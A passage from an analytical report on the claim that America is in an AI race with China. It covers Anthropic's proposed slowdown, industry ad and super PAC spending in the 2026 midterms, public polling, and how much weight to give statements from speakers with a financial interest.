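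The same calculation gives a more favorable result for the law that Amodei proposed, because six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Häggström acknowledges that both results assume all progress stops during the wait. But Anthropic's researchers could keep working with its older models, so the true delay would be shorter.

Parekh also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. Moving senior people is a more convincing sign of a slowdown than a statement of intent, because they would otherwise have been improving the next model. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects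 the public from misuse but does little about Amodei's main worry, that AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have postponed some training, but no measurement yet shows slower progress. A company that delays one training run can use the same computers for other experiments, and a better-prepared run may recover some of the lost time. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The embedded evaluators could show whether progress has slowed by publishing when each large training run began, how much computing power the company used for capability research, and how quickly its internal models improved. They would need the same figures from rivals to show whether the whole industry had slowed or only one company.

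### Positions and commercial interests

Anthropic asked for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. According to The Decoder, it had filed a draft for the offering in early June, three months before Amodei's first essay. Karpf concludes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were already trading when it announced the training delay, so the news came too late to affect the price it had received for them.

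The shares then rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, compared with an offering price of $83. If investors had expected the delay to seriously harm Anthropic's business, the shares should have fallen, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and the price had been volatile. Investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or hoped that the government would soon impose similar limits on Anthropic's competitors.

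Much of what Amodei proposed would help Anthropic in that way. Anthropic already accepts evaluators, and export controls slow its Chinese competitors. But a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days and the power to block training would restrict Anthropic at least as much as anyone else while it is ahead. Delaying its own model and moving its best researchers also give rivals a chance to catch up. A company interested only in profit would have done neither unless it expected to benefit from setting an example.

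OpenAI's support is easier to explain commercially. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, and a company that is behind benefits when the leader slows down. But on the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would restrict OpenAI too. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of delay.

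Nvidia's position closely fits its business interests. Huang opposed a slowdown, which could reduce demand for chips, but signed an accord that does not limit how many chips anyone can buy or how fast anyone can train. Trump's government stood to gain financially from AI, since the Treasury takes a share of some chip sales to China and AI had supported the stock market. Trump himself had less to gain politically. He dismissed the warnings less than two months before the midterm elections, when, ChinaTechNews reports, Americans in both parties were increasingly worried about data centers.

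## Advertising campaigns and public opinion on the race

By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI companies and their investors had spent almost two years promoting the claim that AI development is a race. Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, ran the first ad the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The full page in The Washington Post read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

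The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, aimed at a much larger audience. Its Facebook and television ads in 2025 warned of an AI race with China and urged Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to get ahead. Transformer describes both campaigns but does not say what either cost.

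### Paid influencers

Build American AI prepared a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, the industry's largest political fund, and does not have to name its donors.

In the spring of 2026 the group began paying social media influencers, as WIRED revealed in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. In a video on April 1, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labeled the video an ad but did not say who had paid for it.

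*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that draws on WIRED's reporting, says that a marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 a video. The sample scripts had them warn that China was stealing American jobs, and one ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted women who posted about family and lifestyle to "left-of-center" audiences. This may be because there were more women and Democrats to persuade, since Pew's polling shows that they care less than men and Republicans about American leadership in AI.

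### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a federal override of state AI laws, and it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

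Its ads did not always mention AI. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, its Republican arm ran an ad promoting the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a supporter of technology investment to "defeat China". The ad did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money on elections. Public First's main donors do not oppose the race claim, since Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

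AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows some of the most contested races, with figures from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York's 12th District, Democratic primary** | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
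| **South Carolina, Senate** | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a pro-data-center group | None listed | Graham lost |
| **Montana's 1st District** | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
| **Florida's 25th District** | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| **Nebraska, Senate** | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

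Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. But the network did not get a candidate who opposed regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that primary the industry became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

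Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more successful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. The candidates it backed won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in close races lost, including some whose backers wanted more regulation. Party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI, at least in those races, so the losses do not show that voters rejected the race claim. In South Carolina, though, the money may have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

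Many Democrats ran against the technology industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads on the subject and cites estimates that the ads cost $60 million. It found only two Democratic ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to think the message works. Its count also covers ads about taxes, corruption and the cost of living as well as AI. Still, $60 million is close to what the AI super PACs spent, and suggests that campaigns' own polling had found the industry unpopular.

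### The dispute over data centers

Much of that unpopularity came from data centers, which people blamed for higher electricity bills. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills for a moratorium on building them. When Sanders then held a panel on AI's dangers that included two Chinese scholars, Kelly accused China of running a coordinated push against American data centers and said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

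*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that experts found the idea that China was driving the opposition far-fetched. Samm Sacks of New America thought Chinese state media were "riding that wave" of American discontent, not creating it. Kelly's group also had an interest in the accusation, because its funder, Meta, was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers and equipment.

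A month later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provided some evidence of covert Chinese activity. The company said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Members of the first group posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips saying that data centers raised household electricity costs. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and appeared to be connected to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked users' data.

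Few people seem to have noticed either campaign. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" from the data center campaign, meaning that it did not spread beyond the operators' own activity. It put the second campaign in the lowest category on a scale of reach because the posts stayed on one platform and most got little or no response. OpenAI needs data centers and would have benefited from blaming China for opposition to them, so its finding that the data center campaign had little effect is more credible than a claim of great influence would have been.

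The report revived the accusation anyway. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said the Chinese Communist Party was working to divide Americans over data centers, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026) accused Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of unwittingly helping Beijing, but conceded that the campaign had apparently had little effect.

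A Chinese account can repeat a true statement, so its involvement is not evidence of whether data centers raise electricity prices. OpenAI itself called the debate legitimate. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A few ignored posts on X could not have produced that result, which came despite the claim about the AI race and the accusations about China.

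### What Americans think about winning

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54 percent to 34 percent), and people over 64 were more likely to say so than those under 30 (56 percent to 26 percent).

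An earlier survey found more enthusiasm. In spring 2025, 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. The two surveys used different scales, so comparing them cannot show whether support fell between 2025 and 2026.

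Neither survey measured what people would give up to win. Gallup came closer in the spring of 2025, when it surveyed about 3,100 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, the group Eric Schmidt founded to warn about China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The project wanted the country to move faster on AI, so it had no obvious reason to seek this result.

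Republican voters also seem to want more oversight than Trump does. Kahn reports on a Future of Life Institute poll released the day after Trump called off his order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026. Seventy-nine percent of Republicans favored government safety tests before an AI model's release, and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and people readily approve of safety tests when a question includes no drawbacks.

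In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

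Safety had the largest effect on which proposals people chose. They chose proposals that favored safety over innovation about 56 percent of the time and the others about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. This preference was among the strongest in the United States and did not depend on whether people were on the left or right. It was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

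The proposals did not mention a foreign rival. Someone who prefers safety to innovation might choose differently after seeing the ads, which claimed that choosing safety would let China lead in AI.

### Experiments on race messages

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey experiment that tested similar messages several years before the ads ran. Americans read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article that quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead, Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for all humanity.

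The call to stay ahead made little difference to people's views. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27 percent, but Hawking's warning about the same danger had no clear effect. Three messages and two questions gave six results, so the one striking result could be partly due to chance. People also saw little conflict between competing and cooperating, and on average weakly supported both.

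Every participant in the experiment had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure how that claim affects opinion. Its questions also covered military spending and cooperation, not regulation. Researchers could improve on this by telling only some participants about the race, then asking all of them whether the government should require safety tests that delay new models.

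The most relevant evidence on the inevitability claim comes from research on other subjects. Shortly before the 2000 presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different forecasts of who would win. Both Republicans and Democrats found a candidate's presidency more desirable when they had read that it was more likely. People may therefore come to like an outcome more when they expect it, even if they had opposed it.

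A 2012 study by Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons suggests that people become more accepting of a coming change only when it seems nearly certain. They told some people that the government had definitely decided to lower speed limits and others that it would probably do so. The first group liked the idea more than a comparison group did, and the second group liked it less. If people respond to AI the same way, telling them that nothing can stop it could increase acceptance among those who fully believe the claim and provoke resistance among those who see a chance to stop it, such as a local vote on a data center.

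### How much news coverage is about the race

The public also encountered the race claim in the news. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of writing about AI: as a competition between countries, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as a threat to jobs. Competition was the most common of the four, but it may still have been a small part of all AI news, because they compared it only with the other three.

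CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier analysis of three news sources, found that the number of articles about competition kept growing, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. After that, coverage of other AI topics grew faster. This is evidence that the race was not crowding out other topics, at least in those years.

Both counts end before ChatGPT's release and the ad campaigns. More recent studies examine tone. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American newspapers wrote cautiously about AI and concentrated on everyday uses and present effects, though articles were more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or sellers. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which covers 12,924 news stories from North America, the Middle East, China and India, also found a cautionary bias in North American news. Such coverage would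 have worked against ads meant to make people hurry.

The claim that the US is racing China on AI could be prominent in political news even if the public cared little about it, because reporters who cover politicians have to report what they say. For example, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), a September guide to the debate over AI regulation, listed the fear of China getting ahead as the main argument against regulation and quoted Senator Ted Cruz: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots."

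### The public and the officials

The campaigns seem to have changed public opinion very little. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Americans already leaned that way in GovAI's 2018 survey, when 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46 percent said the same of their own country's, which suggests that industry warnings didn't create this mistaken belief. Support for safety rules was strong in 2025, after years of warnings about China, and remained strong among Republicans in 2026.

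These surveys cannot rule out a small effect, because nobody knows what people would have thought without the ads. Build American AI could measure the effect by running its videos in only some cities, then asking the same survey questions in all of them. Its marketing agency may already have similar data.

Officials were easier to influence than voters. Trump postponed his May order after last-minute objections from David Sacks and, by some accounts, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Leading the Future spent millions, but its candidate in South Carolina still lost. Officials may also have been more receptive already. In the seven-country study, people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and many officials belong to that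 group.

A super PAC can also influence legislators without persuading any voters. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar law, and nobody outside the office would know. The defeats in November probably made the threat of such spending less of a deterrent. Comparing the number of state legislators who sponsor frontier AI bills in 2027 with the number in earlier years should give some idea of how much it still deters them.

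## How much a speaker's interest should count

Leading the Future's donors stood to profit from the policies it supported, and many of the people who say that America is in an AI race stand to profit from them too. That does not make them wrong. A company that sells smoke alarms has an interest in warning people about fires, and the danger is real. But the company would give the same warning if fires were very rare, so the warning is weak evidence of how common they are.

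### What a listener learns from a statement

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival is close to building AGI, and then hears someone say that it is. Let *t* be the probability that this speaker would say so if it were true, and *f* the probability that they would say so if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new probability is

0.4*t* / (0.4*t* + 0.6*f*)

The table works this out for three speakers, with invented values of *t* and *f*.

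| | Would say it if true (*t*) | Would say it if false (*f*) | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gains if people believe it** | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| **Has little at stake** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| **Loses if people believe it** | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The first speaker makes the claim almost regardless of whether it is true, so hearing it is weak evidence. The third speaker rarely makes the claim even when it is true, but is ten times less likely to make it when it is false, so this speaker is the most convincing.

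A speaker's interest can remove most of a statement's value as evidence, but it does not make the statement evidence against the claim. Someone who took the first speaker for a neutral expert and then learned of the interest should lower their estimate from 0.75 to 0.44. They should go below the original 0.4 only if the speaker were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true, perhaps because people use it when they have no better argument.

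Silence from the first speaker would be more revealing. If someone who gains from a race claim declines to make it, the listener's probability that the claim is true should fall from 0.4 to 0.14.

Five such speakers who had each studied the question separately would raise the probability to 0.61. If four of them were only repeating the first, it would stay at 0.44.

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that the leaders of AI companies have been selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI. Someone who doubted those benefits would be unlikely to get the job, or to want it. A company's leader can therefore be sincere and still have a high *f*, because whoever held the job would probably believe the same thing whether or not it was true. If Amodei believes what he writes, as Karpf thinks, that alone does not show how much weight his belief deserves.

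### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a decision-maker can learn from the cheap talk of a better-informed adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the decision-maker's. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a simple version in which the adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number measures how close China is to the American frontier. An official wants to estimate it correctly, while the adviser wants the official's estimate to be too high by *b*.

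If the official trusted exact figures, the adviser would add *b* to each one. The official would learn to subtract *b*, the adviser would add more, and the official would stop believing exact figures. A vague answer can still be credible. When *b* is 0.1, the adviser can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3, and the official then guesses the middle of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. An adviser who knows the number is 0.3 would like the official to guess 0.4. Both guesses miss that by 0.25, so the adviser gains nothing by giving the wrong answer. When *b* is 0.05, the adviser can credibly distinguish three ranges. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the official can learn nothing from the adviser.

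Many people who make claims about an AI race want the same decision whatever the facts are. A contractor may want a larger Pentagon budget whether China is ahead or behind. In Wolitzky's account, a speaker who always wants approval cannot convey any information about whether approval is the right decision.

Such a speaker can still be informative about comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. Because the seller doesn't care which one sells, the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one-half to two-thirds. Similarly, a contractor that earns equally from drones and software could give honest advice about which the Pentagon needs more.

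Actions can be more credible than words. Michael Spence shared the 2001 economics prize partly for showing when people can credibly convey information by doing something costly, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains. His main example was education. Suppose a worker gains $50,000 by convincing employers of their ability, and a degree costs able workers $30,000 in money and effort but less able workers $70,000. Only able workers will get the degree, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful.

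A delay in training a model is good evidence that a developer is worried about AI only if an unworried developer would not have found the delay worthwhile. If a developer loses little by delaying, or wins favor with regulators, an unworried one might do the same. Even a delay that requires a large sacrifice shows only what the developer believes, and that belief may be wrong.

### What happens when speakers disclose an interest

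The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is disclosure, which is meant to let listeners allow for the bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people do not discount biased advice enough, and that disclosure can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full. Some of the 147 students closely examined jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and advised others, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value. The estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

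| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average advice** | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| **Average estimate** | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| **Average size of error** | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the average gap between advice and estimate grew by less than $2.50. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead someone who knew about their incentive.

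The average estimate in the last column is almost exactly right only because high and low guesses canceled out. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so discounting inflated advice sometimes took them further from the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and house prices, was designed to avoid this problem. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000, or $255,000 if they had to disclose this incentive. Researchers have found the advisers' exaggeration easier to reproduce than the effect on listeners' estimates.

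Disclosure works better in some professions. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made financial and medical advisers less biased, since their professional norms often call for putting clients first. A lobbyist's client is the company, not the senator listening, so the students' results may be a better guide to lobbying.

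*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that people gave biased advice less weight when they also heard from an adviser with no conflict of interest. They did so only if they received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could easily see the bias. A congressional committee could meet the first two conditions by questioning witnesses with and without a conflict together and stating who pays them.

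In the coin and house experiments, listeners earned less when advisers disclosed their conflict of interest than when they did not. But secrecy can also mislead listeners, because they may mistake the first speaker in the Bayesian example for the second. *The Closing Window* mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. Readers who did not know who had paid for the site could not take the funder's interest into account.

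### Sponsored research in medicine

In medicine, researchers can compare the findings of studies by who paid for them. A Cochrane review, summarized in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, analyzed 48 papers that did this. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked, and less likely to find harms.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of 106 trials with mixed funding.

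A favorable result is weak evidence when 92 percent of trials produce one. If only 40 percent of the treatments in those 303 trials were better, a favorable result could raise the probability that a given treatment was better to at most 43 percent (0.4 divided by 0.92), even if every better treatment got a favorable result. But companies have reason to pay for large trials of treatments they already expect to work, so the true share may be well above 40 percent. Trials with favorable results may also be cited more, which would make them more common in this sample.

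These figures don't apply directly to AI. Clinical trials have control groups and written protocols, which limit a sponsor's influence on the result. A company's statement about China's intentions has neither, so the company's interest could affect it more. Researchers could measure the effect by collecting dated forecasts about AI from people with and without a financial stake, then scoring the forecasts for accuracy later.

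### Who promoted the race claim

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, concludes that from 2017 to 2025 the technology industry used the race claim to seek export controls, military partnerships and looser regulation. According to an article in Transformer by one of the four, the evidence includes Altman's warning to intelligence officials, Schmidt's commission, the Pentagon's AI contractors and the campaign against California's safety bill.

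Personal and financial ties connect government to AI companies and their funders. Under Biden, several people who worked on the chip controls had overlapped at the think tank CSET and the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Under Trump, the technology appointees Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI, respectively. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

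The article acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The two networks also used the race to argue for opposite policies on selling chips to China. This suggests that *f* is high for many speakers, since people seem able to use the claim to support almost any policy they already want.

However, industry may not be the main source of the claim. He and Heeks attribute the "AI cold war" framing largely to officials and policy commentators who consider AI vital to national security. They list the promotion of commercial interests among critics' objections to the framing.

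Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the claim is false. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also calls the race between the two countries "a convenient fiction", but its reason is that innovations spread too quickly for a lead to matter.

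Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion rests on what China has said and done. For example, Transformer reports that China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies, rather than to a decisive weapon. Showing who profits from the race claim adds almost nothing to this evidence, because people who profit would make the claim whether or not it was true. But "fiction" is the wrong word for the wider contest, since Chinese companies are competing closely with American ones.

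Because the study starts with people who made the race claim, it cannot show how many people with the same interests never made it, or how many people without an interest made it. Researchers could find out by taking every statement on AI policy submitted to Congress in a given year, recording each author's stake, and counting how many authors with and without a stake made the claim.

Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The article nevertheless describes the foundation's connections in detail. Journalists have little to gain by drawing attention to their own funder's influence, so that part of the account is more credible.

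### Applying the same test to everyone

Safety organizations, their funders and the industry's critics have interests too. For each, the table gives one statement the group would probably make regardless of the facts, and one that would be more informative because it goes against the group's interest.

| | Statement that fits the interest | Statement against the interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip sellers** | Selling to China helps America win | Buyers are smuggling our chips |
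| **Frontier developers** | Strict rules would let China win | Our own model is too dangerous to sell |
| **Investors** | Companies must keep building data centers | The industry has built too many |
| **Defense contractors** | The Pentagon needs more AI | The Pentagon's existing systems are good enough |
| **Officials** | My policy is keeping America ahead | My policy has failed |
| **Safety organizations** | AI is becoming more dangerous | The danger is smaller than we thought |
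| **Funders of safety work** | Our grants reduce the danger | Our grants made little difference |
| **Critics of the industry** | The race is an excuse to avoid regulation | China really is trying to reach AGI first |

Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling Nvidia computers into China. By this standard, his statement is better evidence of smuggling than the same statement from Anthropic, which wants tighter controls.

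The table is only a starting point, because a speaker's interests can be mixed. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. If that publicity is worth more to the company than the lost sales, the statement belongs in the middle column.

Selection affects safety organizations much as it affects AI companies. People usually join because they already fear AI, and someone who stopped fearing it might leave. Some could probably earn more at an AI company, so money is unlikely to be their main motive. But Loewenstein and colleagues point out that power and status can also create conflicts of interest. Safety organizations that share a funder may share its assumptions, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent groups. A group whose funder has close ties to Anthropic may find it easier to criticize OpenAI than Anthropic.

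Critics of the race framing have interests too. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the framing helps American AI companies win government support. The institute campaigns against the industry's power, so it would probably object to race claims even if China were racing. It may be right about who benefits, but its argument, like the companies' own statements, is weak evidence about whether China is racing.

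### Whether calls to slow down protect the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, though this count doesn't measure how often the behavior changed a law. The most common patterns included arguments that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing laws. But a company that benefits from saying a rule stifles innovation can still be right.

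Critics of Amodei make a different charge, that a leading company is asking for rules to hold back its competitors. Rules can do this because testing and audits cost about the same for companies of any size. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Karpf also warns that Anthropic will want to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause training somewhat supports that prediction.

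A defender of Anthropic can reply that a rule may help the company proposing it and still protect the public. Amodei's proposals exempt developers below the frontier, which spares small companies the cost, and parts of the proposals would restrict Anthropic too. If regulation protected the leading companies from competition so well, more of them would presumably ask for it, but OpenAI's president helped to fund Leading the Future.

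Suspicion of motives can also become impossible to disprove. *The Closing Window* expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because they profit from development, while critics who allege regulatory capture say companies support restraint because it protects them. Each could be true of different companies or different rules. But a critic who treats support for a rule and opposition to it as equally good proof of greed learns nothing from what companies do. It is better to ask of each proposal whether it would still be worth adopting if a company other than Anthropic were ahead.

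### Better evidence than motive

What people do with their own money can show what they believe. Aschenbrenner's investments were evidence that he believed his forecast about computing, but not that he believed his claim about China. A useful test is whether the speaker would lose money if the claim were false. A contractor that warns of a race and sells the remedy fails this test, because it gets paid even if the warning is false.

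Another test is whether a speaker says the same thing to different audiences. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors, two years after jogging around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind, but both the jog and the warning suited his company. Biden's officials were more consistent. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that private conversations with senior officials always came back to China. This suggests the officials believed what they said, though they also use private briefings to persuade reporters.

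Accepting checks is a good sign because it lets other people verify the speaker's claims. If a speaker claims to have proof that would be easy to show but won't show it, listeners should suspect that the facts are less favorable. The Air Force lost credibility in this way when analysts finally examined its list of suspected Soviet missile sites. Companies and governments sometimes have legitimate secrets, but they can often let an outsider examine the evidence in confidence. The outsider has to be independent, though. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that the evaluator METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

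Disinterested experts can do more to settle a question than any number of interested speakers. In the Bayesian example, the interested speaker raised the listener's probability from 0.40 to 0.44. If an expert with little at stake then makes the same claim, the probability rises to 0.78. If the expert studies the question and declines to make the claim, it falls to 0.09.

Even experts do not always correct for conflicts of interest. Maderer (2019), of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a study in which telling a medical journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts did not change their recommendations. A reviewer's approval therefore does not mean the reviewer has corrected for the author's interest.

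The right expert also depends on which part of the race claim is in doubt. Scholars of China can judge whether its government is trying to reach AGI first. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that most Chinese discussion lacks the "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI that he sees in the United States. AI researchers know most about whether AI will soon improve itself fast enough to give one country a lasting lead, and many of them work for the companies in the race or own shares in them. They can make their opinions more useful by predicting what AI will be able to do by a given date, so others can check whether they were right.
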